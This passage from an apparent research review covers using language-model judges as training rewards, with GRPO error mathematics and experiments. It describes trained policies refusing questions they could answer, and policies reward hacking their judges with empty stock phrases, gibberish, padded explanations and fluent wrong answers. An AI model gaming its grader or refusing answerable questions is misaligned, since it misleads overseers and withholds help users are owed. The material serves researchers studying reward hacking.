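| TheoremQA | 34.8% | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| BBEH | 8.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |

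The gains over the starting model are large, but they come from both the new questions and the judge, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The first three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a lenient grader could hardly inflate the scores. GPT-4o checked the answers on the separate mathematics benchmarks, so the judge used in training did not grade the model it had helped train.

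Chen and colleagues compared xVerify with Math-Verify, a program that checks mathematical answers by rules, as rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. People graded the final answers, so this is the most trustworthy test here. The model scored 54.6% before training, 73.0% after training with xVerify and 72.2% after training with Math-Verify, so the rule-based program produced nearly all of the gain without a judge.

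Shen and colleagues tested a judge without reference answers. Most of their policies had fewer than a billion parameters. The judge read the policy's solution and answered with a single token, "Yes" or "No". On school mathematics, where the judge was Qwen3-8B, a program ran the policy's code and compared the result with the known answer, so no judge graded the final test:

| Training of the 125-million-parameter policy | Accuracy on GSM8K |
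|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | 25.3% |
| Correct answers to 7,356 questions | 30.5% |
| Judge, about 385,000 questions | 33.1% |
| GPT-4's answers to the same 385,000 questions | 36.0% |
| Correct answers and judge combined | 35.1% |

Training with the judge beat training with correct answers, but it used about fifty times as many questions. When both used the same questions, checking against GPT-4's answers worked better than the judge, even though some of those answers were wrong. Shen and colleagues conclude that their rewards beat these imperfect reference answers, but this holds only when they add a second model trained to grade such solutions, which raised accuracy to 40.7%. Reference answers that Qwen3-8B wrote without reasoning led to only 28.9%, so this model was more useful as a judge than as a source of quick reference answers.

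In the competition mathematics experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was the judge and Qwen3-0.6B was the model being trained. The test had 30 problems from each of three years, and the model attempted each problem 32 times. Its average accuracy over the three years was 12.4% before training, 12.3% after training with correct answers, 15.6% with the judge and additional questions, and 17.5% with both. In some other runs that relied on a judge alone, accuracy fell while rewards stayed high. Adding questions with known answers prevented this.

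### Judges in laboratories' own training

Some large laboratories have described using similar judges in training. In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored the new model's responses against a reference answer, partly because fixed rules can reject correct answers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a mathematics judge trained on about 800,000 examples. The judge reasoned before giving its verdict and was right in 98.5% of manual spot checks, compared with 84.4% for a version that returned only a score. Moonshot used the reasoning version in training.

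In NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's software for this kind of training, a separate program calls the judge after the policy finishes an answer and converts the verdict into a reward. In the software's documentation, NVIDIA recommends rules over a judge wherever rules are sufficient, because they are faster, cheaper and more stable.

### Cost, delay and failed verdicts

In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o graded 800 answers for $1.48, or about 0.2 cents each, and for $2.45 when it reasoned first. At those prices, the 400,000 verdicts in a typical run by Yang and colleagues would cost $740 without reasoning and about $1,200 with it. Running more experiments multiplies this cost, which is one reason to use an open judge instead.

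An open judge needs its own computing power. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists keeping the judge in memory during training as one of the main drawbacks of using one, and proposes a method without a judge. This method trains the policy to make the reference answer more probable, and the paper reports that it does at least as well as training with a judge on several benchmarks.

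How long a judge takes depends mostly on how much it writes. The 7-billion-parameter xVerify model took about a third of a second per answer, while JudgeLM 33B took 4.5 seconds. On a set of school mathematics solutions, Qwen3-8B took 49 seconds to give one-token verdicts and 360 seconds to rate the same solutions against a reference on a scale from 1 to 10. The policy can't complete a training step until its answers have rewards, so a slow judge can leave expensive processors idle. Too many simultaneous requests can also overload the judge and cause timeouts, so one of NVIDIA's example configurations allows at most 64 at once.

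Sometimes the judge's reply contains no readable verdict. In one NVIDIA example, where the judge decides whether a policy wrongly refused a harmless request, the policy's answer then gets a reward of 0.5. Under GRPO, this can have the same effect as a full reward. If the judge rejects seven answers in a group of eight and its reply to the other is unreadable, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct one. Leaving that answer out of the group would be safer, although a policy that could confuse the judge might then avoid being penalized for wrong answers.

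NVIDIA advises developers to treat a failed call, such as a timeout, differently from an unreadable verdict. Its software can record failed calls separately and exclude them from the results, because they contain no information about the answer. Searching the reply for a fixed verdict label can return the wrong verdict when the judge reasons first. The example program uses the first label it finds, so if the judge mentions "REFUSED" while considering both options and then decides on "COMPLIED", the program records a refusal. NVIDIA recommends removing the judge's reasoning before searching. If every reward in a run is 0, NVIDIA suggests first checking whether the labels in the prompt match those in the program.

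## What wrong labels do to the trained model

A judge's errors can slow the policy's learning, stop it or make the policy worse. The outcome depends on how often the judge errs and whether its errors follow a pattern. Random errors are the simpler case because researchers can calculate their effect.

### Random errors and the sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO learns from a judge that errs at random. Suppose the policy answers a question wrongly with probability *w*. With *J* as Youden's J (TPR minus FPR), the average reward is

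$$q = \text{TPR}\,(1-w) + \text{FPR}\,w = \text{TPR} - Jw$$

Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). GRPO subtracts *q* from each reward and divides by σ. A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so their expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jw}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-w)}{\sigma}$$

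The gap between them is *J*/σ. If *J* is above 0, right answers become more probable on average. If *J* is 0, training has no direction, and if *J* is below 0, the policy learns to answer wrongly. For a question with one right and one wrong answer and a learning rate η, *w* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Consider a judge that accepts 25% of wrong answers and rejects 25% of correct ones (*J* = 0.5). The policy learns half as fast as it would with a perfect judge when half of the policy's answers are wrong, and about a third as fast when a tenth are wrong.

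Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Tests established whether each program was correct, and the researchers then reversed some of the verdicts at random. The policy solved 12.8% of new problems before training. The "gap" column applies the formula to this starting point:

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Gap *J*/σ | Accuracy after training |
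|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 2.99 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 1.54 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 1.56 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 0.68 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | −0.20 | 0.2% |

The sign of *J* predicts the direction in every row, but the formula predicts speed less well. The second and third rows have the same gap but different results, probably because the formula assumes very large groups. The judge in the third row accepts only about 4% of answers, so most groups of eight contain no accepted answer and give the policy no training signal. The collapse in the last row is also much faster than its small gap would suggest. Rad and colleagues think the policy may have written longer and longer answers, which the program cut off and scored as 0.

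They conclude that random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. The experiment doesn't show this, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. The conclusion also holds only without the KL penalty, the term that keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself. With the penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller *J* leaves it closer to where it started.

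The derivation makes several other assumptions:

- The judge is equally likely to accept any right answer to the question, and equally likely to accept any wrong one, whatever its form.
- The error rates stay the same during training. In practice they can rise as the policy adapts to the judge.
- Each training step is small.
- The policy sometimes gives the right answer, since training can only reinforce answers that it produces.

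The assumption about form is the least realistic for a language-model judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that most judges nearly always repeat their verdict when given the same prompt. Such a judge either always accepts "Leo Messi" or always rejects it. The formula applies to each question separately, so a judge with an average *J* of 0.8 may have a *J* of 1 on most questions and 0 or less on the others, where longer training would not help.

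### How much noise training tolerated

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, where the reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In some groups, chosen at random, they reversed every test result. They then scored the policy with correct tests on 90 other problems. It scored 0.487 before training. The table shows its average score late in training, over four to six runs per row:

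| Groups reversed | Score | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (very wide) |

The average loss was less than one point at every tested rate of wrong labels up to 20%, although the intervals include losses of three or four points.

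Reversing every label in a group is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of each advantage but not its size, because the rewards are as spread out as before. If 10% of groups are reversed, an answer's advantage averages 80% of its normal value (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8). In a group of eight with one right answer and yes-or-no rewards, the right answer's advantage averages 2.12 instead of 2.65.

Reversing each reward independently with a 10% chance lowers that average further, to about 1.86, because this noise also widens the spread of rewards within the group, and GRPO divides by that spread. The noise can also create differences between answers that are all wrong. If all eight answers are wrong and the whole group is reversed, every answer gets a reward of 1 and the policy learns nothing. If the rewards are reversed independently, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong answer is rewarded.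 The rewarded answers are random, so these updates cancel out on average, but they make learning more erratic.

The experiments fit this explanation. Without noise, the final score was 0.884. With 10% noise, it was 0.883 when Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups, 0.863 when they reversed all the test results of single answers, and 0.852 when they reversed single test results. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did better with whole groups reversed. Most of the comparisons rest on only one or two runs.

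A judge that grades each answer separately will rarely reverse a whole group, so its errors could do more harm than the table suggests. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read the program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for correct rewards. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it fell to 0.652 by the end of training.

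Both models accepted over 90% of the passing programs, but more of the small model's acceptances were wrong. This suggests that false acceptances caused the damage. It isn't proof, because each model had only one run and graded a different policy's programs.

### Reward corrections and the cost of false rejections

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can correct the reward in the same way as a benchmark score:

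$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

The corrected reward averages (TPR − FPR)/*J* = 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as with a perfect judge. In GRPO, however, the normalization cancels the correction as long as *J* is positive. The correction can make a difference if the error rates vary within a group, such as between short and long answers. In a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction mostly acts like a higher learning rate.

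Plesner and colleagues mention two studies of how to correct for wrong labels. Cai and colleagues (2025) tested reward corrections when training on mathematics, both with artificial errors and with a model as the verifier. Mansouri and colleagues (2025) derived a correction to the GRPO update. Plesner and colleagues trained without corrections, so their results don't show when one would help. A correction based on two overall error rates can't fix the rewards for a question on which the judge always rejects the right answer.

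Reducing labeling errors helps. *TinyV* (2025) uses a small language model to recheck mathematical answers that a rule-based program has rejected. With this recheck, the policy learned faster and ended up more accurate, which is evidence that false rejections slow learning.

The formula for the gap suggests that false rejections matter most once nearly all answers are right. At that point, a perfect judge's rewards hardly vary, so a rare wrong answer gets a very negative advantage. If the judge rejects many right answers, the rewards vary more and the wrong answer's advantage is less negative. In the model of Rad and colleagues, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² without false rejections, where *t* is the training time, but only in proportion to 1/*t* with them.

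False acceptances do more harm than false rejections on hard questions. In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, where most answers were wrong, accepting 70% of wrong answers led to lower accuracy than rejecting 70% of right ones. According to the formula, the two kinds of error are equally harmful when half of the answers are wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, concludes more generally that false acceptances do more harm at equal *J*. The formula supports this only for questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

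### Errors that repeat

Random errors partly cancel out when a question recurs in training, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time keeps rewarding the same behavior. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested hand-picked patterns of systematic error on a simple task. Some patterns only delayed learning, some stopped it early, and some made it collapse. Neither the error rate nor *J* predicted the outcome well. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

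Some repeated false acceptances do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a set of Python tasks whose few tests always accept certain faulty programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with these tests and five times with about a hundred stricter tests per task. After 400 steps, the models trained with the weak tests were 0.20 points less accurate on new tasks (upper confidence bound 0.75 points), although their training rewards had been 8.4 points too high.

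The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of faulty programs, and false acceptances did not become more common during training. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without introducing new ones. Results could differ with larger models or longer runs.

Yue and Vance found something similar for factual questions. They built a grader that accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of all wrong answers. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83–85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had learned to give the wrong answers that the grader accepted. On new questions the grader accepted only 35–36%, as expected by chance. The policy had memorized wrong answers to individual training questions, and it had no way to predict which wrong answers to a new question would be accepted.

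### How eleven rejections removed a category

In the same study, false rejections did much more damage when they fell on one kind of question. Yue and Vance trained two policies, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in 814 runs of 120 steps, each using 750 questions. An accepted answer earned 1 point, and "I don't know" earned half a point.

Most of their judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained policies' answers, and the policies learned to answer almost every question. The trained Llama policy gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key supplied the reward.

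To teach the policies to refuse, Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the answers. But 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any grader this strict has to reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). The judge's scores determine which right answers it rejects.

Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. The judge gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a probability of 0.96, which was below the threshold of 0.98. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had known, including those of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It did so for only 1% of the 65 present-day capitals it had known.

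This can happen through the GRPO step. Suppose a group contains seven answers of "Rome", all rejected, and one "I don't know". The refusal has the highest reward, so its advantage is +2.65, while each "Rome" gets −0.38. The wording of a question usually shows whether it concerns a former state, so the policy can extend the refusal to states it never saw in training.

Across four judges, Llama also learned to refuse to name 62–95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. One of these judges rejected 84% of the former capitals that Llama had named correctly and 46% of the present-day ones. The policy trained with that judge refused to name 89% of the former capitals and 5% of the present-day ones, a much wider gap than the judge's own.

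To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of rejections copied from another judge. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve right answers:

| Rejected out of twelve | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

This is strong evidence of causation, even with only two runs per figure. But the twelve verdicts don't explain the whole loss, since Llama still refused 31% of the capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve. A strict grader leads to many refusals whichever answers it rejects. With a more lenient list, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected all twelve.

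The Llama policy could still name most of the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused. Training with the strict judge had mainly changed which questions it answered. Across all new questions, forced answers were 1.8 points less accurate than before training.

Yue and Vance chose former capitals because they had seen the judges reject them, so the example is not typical of all categories. But they found a second case in questions of the form "In what country is X?". On new questions of this kind that Llama had reliably answered correctly, policies trained with strict judges refused 83%, compared with 42% for policies trained with equally strict random rejections and 3% for those trained with the answer key. They did not test larger policies or long answers.

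*Checking the Checkers* describes false rejections as the benign kind of error. These results are an exception, because the policy can recognize the kind of question on which correct answers are rejected.

### Why a vote did not help, and which graders did

The table compares the graders on questions from PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure things. "Score" is the average reward on new questions with corrected labels, on a scale from 0 to 100:

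| Source of the reward | Former capitals refused: Llama | Former capitals refused: Qwen | Score: Llama | Score: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 80.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 81.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, strict | 98% | 82% | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Vote of five judges, strict | 95% | 85% | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| Answer key | 2% | 0% | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge with reference | 0% | 0% | 85.9 | 72.6 |
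| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 0% | 0% | 84.2 | 72.8 |
| Policy's own majority answer | 11% | 9% | 82.9 | 71.2 |

By ROC-AUC, the usual measure, the vote was better than any single judge, scoring 0.96 and 0.90 on the two policies' answers compared with at most 0.94 and 0.87. But it rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right answers about former states. The judges came from different companies but gave low scores to the same things. When one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three did too in 76–88% of cases. A less strict vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

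The answer key and the judge with a reference avoided the loss because they could check each capital. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also avoided it, presumably because it could recall the capitals. But a reference is not enough if the threshold is too high. When Yue and Vance made the judge with a reference equally strict, the policies trained with it again refused many questions about former capitals.

An answer key can also cause refusals. On Natural Questions, the key used string matching and rejected 37–39% of the right answers. These rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama refused 70% of new questions, and in four of six runs Qwen replied "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those four Qwen policies were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% before training, so they had lost knowledge as well.

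A policy can be trained on its own majority answer, without a judge or an answer key. Before training, Yue and Vance had the policy answer each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they rewarded that answer during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over both policies and three sets of questions, this method scored only 0.2 points lower than training with the answer key.

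Training a policy on its own majority vote works because a grader's knowledge of the answers barely helps the policy on new questions. With graders that knew the answers, the policy corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than with its own majority vote. It mostly learned when its answers were reliable, and the agreement among them already indicates that.

Using the policy's majority answer as the label fails if the policy is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, when 20 to 25 of Qwen's 32 answers agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time, and training with the majority answer scored 3.4 points lower than training with the answer key. Researchers therefore still need some labeled answers to choose how many of the policy's answers must agree before the majority is used as a label.

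### Why accuracy and refusal rates miss the loss

If a model stops answering a small category of questions, its overall figures may not change much. Of the 750 PopQA test questions, only 11 asked for former capitals that Llama knew. Refusing all 11 lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and a drop that small could have many causes.

The refusal rate is no better as a warning, because a strict judge mainly changes which questions the policy refuses. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same overall refusal rate. In the experiment with the more lenient list, the policy that had lost the category refused fewer questions overall (6%) than the policy that had kept it (8%). The policy that had lost the category also had an average reward 2.6 points lower, but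 that alone would not have been enough to identify which questions were affected.

Yue and Vance recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question after training. Before training, researchers can have the judge grade the answers the policy gives most consistently and count the rejections for each kind of question, which requires no human labels. With strict judges, this count predicted fairly well which kinds of question Llama would later refuse (rank correlation 0.65), but with a more lenient threshold it predicted almost nothing (0.14).

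The count also depends on how finely researchers divide the questions. The judges rejected only 18% of Llama's most consistent right answers about capitals, the lowest share for any kind of question, because most of those questions were about familiar countries. A single count for all capitals would have hidden the problem with former states.

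## When the policy learns to exploit the judge

Researchers usually test a judge on answers from models it hasn't helped train. During training, the policy moves toward whatever the judge accepts, so it may start writing answers of a kind the test hardly covered. Reward hacking arises this way, which is why a judge that agrees well with people can still fail as a reward.

### How the false positive rate rises

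Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers. Of the untrained policy's wrong answers, 98% are ordinary mistakes, and the judge accepts 5% of these. The other 2% are misleading, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The judge's false positive rate (FPR) is then 6.7%. If training raises the misleading share of wrong answers to 60%, the FPR rises to 56% and Youden's J falls from 0.88 to 0.39, although the judge has not changed.

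Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a rise. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K, graded its own answers without a reference, and learned to prefer those it had accepted to those it had rejected. An answer key that the model never saw showed how many were right. Zhou had the model answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low:

| | Before training | After training |
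|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted by the judge | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted (FPR) | 65% | 91% |
| J | 0.31 | 0.06 |

When the reward was based on the answer key instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's leniency did not change. The rise in acceptance therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts.

Rad and colleagues' result that any J above 0 is enough assumes that the judge's error rates are fixed and that it is equally lenient toward all kinds of wrong answer. GRPO makes a kind of answer more common whenever the judge accepts it more often than the average answer to the same question. In the example above, if the untrained policy gets a question right 5% of the time, the judge accepts 11% of its answers overall. It accepts misleading answers 90% of the time, which is almost as far above that average as the 95% for right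 answers. To be safe, a judge has to accept right answers more often than *each* kind of wrong answer the policy can produce.

Even then, the misleading kind may spread first because it is easier to learn. The same empty phrase can work for every question, while the right answer changes with each one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing explanations in the literature for false positives. In one, the trained model only inherits its cheating from the starting model, and in the other, training amplifies it. The paper points out that the inheritance prediction doesn't account for the same parameters producing the answers to every question.

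### Fluent mistakes and judges without a reference

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied how far policies exploit different judges. Wang trained two small policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO, using eight judges in twelve judge-policy pairs. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference. The reward was the judge's probability of "Yes", adjusted for its general leniency. To measure the false-positive rate (FPR), Wang set each threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start of training.

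The table shows the seven judges that graded the smaller policy, which got 33% of new problems right before training:

| Judge | ROC-AUC at the start | FPR at the start | FPR in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
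| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Acceptance of answers to new problems rose in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, and it never rose more than four points (about one standard error) above its starting value in any of the twelve pairs.

Wang repeated the training with true labels as the reward to check whether the method could teach the policies anything. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), whereas with the judges it finished at or below its starting accuracy. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points with true labels, which could be chance. The judges therefore may not explain why it failed to improve, but the weakest judges did cause its collapse, since its accuracy with true labels was still 32% at step 150.

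Accuracy on the training problems was a misleading measure of learning. It rose early in eleven of the twelve pairs, but in the four of those that Wang checked, it rose mostly because the policy had become less random in its choice of words. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled its words, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most probable word.

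The judges missed errors such as the wrong sum in one accepted answer. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly calculated 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then wrote 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5 7B judge, the strongest in the study, scored this answer 0.82.

Most of the wrong answers the judge accepted contained mistakes of this ordinary kind. In a sample of 220, 127 had an incorrect problem setup, 54 an arithmetic slip and 28 a misread quantity. In nearly every pair, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones.

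Judges with a higher starting AUC were generally fooled less. Wang measured how much a policy fooled its judge as the rise in FPR divided by the largest possible rise. Across the twelve pairs, this share had a rank correlation of −0.69 with starting AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval should be wider, because the pairs share judges and policies. Starting AUC doesn't explain all the variation between judges. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B started with almost the same AUC, but the policy raised the FPR to 76% with one and 86% with the other.

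Another theory is that the judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own quality. One planned comparison contradicts this. The small policy's judge was six times its size and the larger policy's judge was five times its size, yet the larger policy took 3.5 times as long to fool its judge. But Wang concludes that twelve pairs are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

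These results may not carry over directly to short factual answers, which contain no calculation where an error could go unnoticed. Zhou included one factual test, TruthfulQA, and found no exploitation, but the model already answered 89% of the questions truthfully, so there were few wrong answers to reinforce. Zhou shows that the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. Hard factual questions, which produce more wrong answers, could therefore still be vulnerable.

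### Empty answers and judges with a reference

Judges given a reference answer, which should make fluent mistakes easy to catch, have still accepted responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only a stock phrase for introducing a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had the reference answer but kept accepting them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a single such phrase made up 94% of the outputs.

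Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, such as lone punctuation marks and introductory phrases, for questions from five datasets. The table compares how often the judges accepted them with Cohen's kappa between the judge and people on ordinary answers. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one dataset:

| Judge | Kappa with people | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case |
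|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Small trained judge of Su and colleagues | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted these responses more than four times as often. The rates depend heavily on the prompt and the exact responses. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B with a different prompt and their own set of trick responses. It accepted at most 1.3% in each of six categories, including lone symbols.

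Yang and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-72B as their training judge, but it accepted none of the wrong answers in their human check. A weakness in the judge therefore does no harm unless the policy learns to exploit it.

Huang and colleagues had already found that improving a judge's accuracy does not prevent a policy from exploiting it. They fine-tuned a model to recheck mathematics answers that a rule-based program had rejected, which raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. After about 450 steps of training a policy with this judge, however, the reward rose sharply while the policy's real performance collapsed. The policy had learned to earn reward by writing a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when the judge was the original model, before fine-tuning, and 55.0% when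 the reward came from the rules alone.

### Which weakness a policy finds first

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) explains such differences by exposure, which is the rate at which the untrained policy produces a certain kind of empty answer multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. The policy in the paper wrote 256 answers per training step. If 4% of these are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of that kind, the policy receives about six false rewards per step. A kind that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that makes up only 0.3% of the answers produces only about 0.7. GRPO should therefore amplify the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

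Lyu and colleagues tested this with a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, seven judges and 14 known kinds of empty answer. On its own, the policy wrote only 19 of these in 174,760 answers, so they added examples of each kind to its fine-tuning data, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%, and varied which kinds were common. They counted a kind as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five points in two successive tests.

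Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the one that the policy produced most often in only two. Lyu and colleagues also calculated how well several scores separated exploited from unexploited kinds across 24 of the runs:

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
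| How often the judge accepts the kind | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces it | 0.847 |
| The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

The added examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is far from normal practice. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two kinds of example, which together made up 3–3.8% of the data, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure again correctly predicted which kind the policy would exploit first in all six runs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that two of six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning after learning from examples of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Still, researchers have tested exposure only on one small policy, on mathematics, and for tricks they already knew.

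The policy exploited the judge only on hard questions, which it got right about 17% of the time before training, compared with 76% for easy ones. One reason is that GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when accepted answers are rare. Here that advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard questions as on the easy ones. Another reason is that an empty answer spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to the hard questions and 61–67% of answers to the easy ones, so many empty answers that could spread on the hard questions would not spread on the easy ones.

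### What a static score can predict

Wang found that a judge's starting AUC was informative, while Lyu and colleagues found that accuracy was misleading. The most likely explanation is that the policies exploited different kinds of answers. Wang's policies learned to write more of the fluent mistakes they had made from the start. The initial AUC was measured on such mistakes, so it reflected the weakness they later exploited. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited empty answers, which are almost absent from an ordinary test set.

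Exposure can distinguish between the 14 kinds of answer within a run, but accuracy can't, because a judge has only one accuracy on a set of questions. This explains part of the gap between 0.974 and 0.379. But accuracy also failed to identify the vulnerable judges. The fine-tuned judge of Huang and colleagues had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for its base model. On hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in one.

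A static test can be more useful if it includes the right kinds of bad answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain decisions made by access-control rules, where a program can calculate exactly which reasons mattered. Before training, they measured how often each grader scored the worse of two explanations higher. The test explanations included some padded with irrelevant reasons. If the test had included only right and wrong answers, this rate would equal one minus the AUC.

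One grader that couldn't detect padding made the wrong choice 21% of the time. The model trained with it learned to cite more reasons, and the score the grader gave it reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an LLM judge that mostly ranked explanations correctly did no harm. The test predicted the kind of failure, but the damage varied in size between repetitions.

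### Judges that reason before grading

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether stronger judges and longer reasoning prevent this exploitation. Their judges scored the general quality of responses, a looser standard than factual correctness. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

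Policies learned to exploit judges that gave a score without reasoning, whatever the judge's size. These policies got nearly perfect scores from the judge used in training while their scores from the gold judge fell, although this happened later with larger judges. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because policies trained with them also got high scores from the gold judge.

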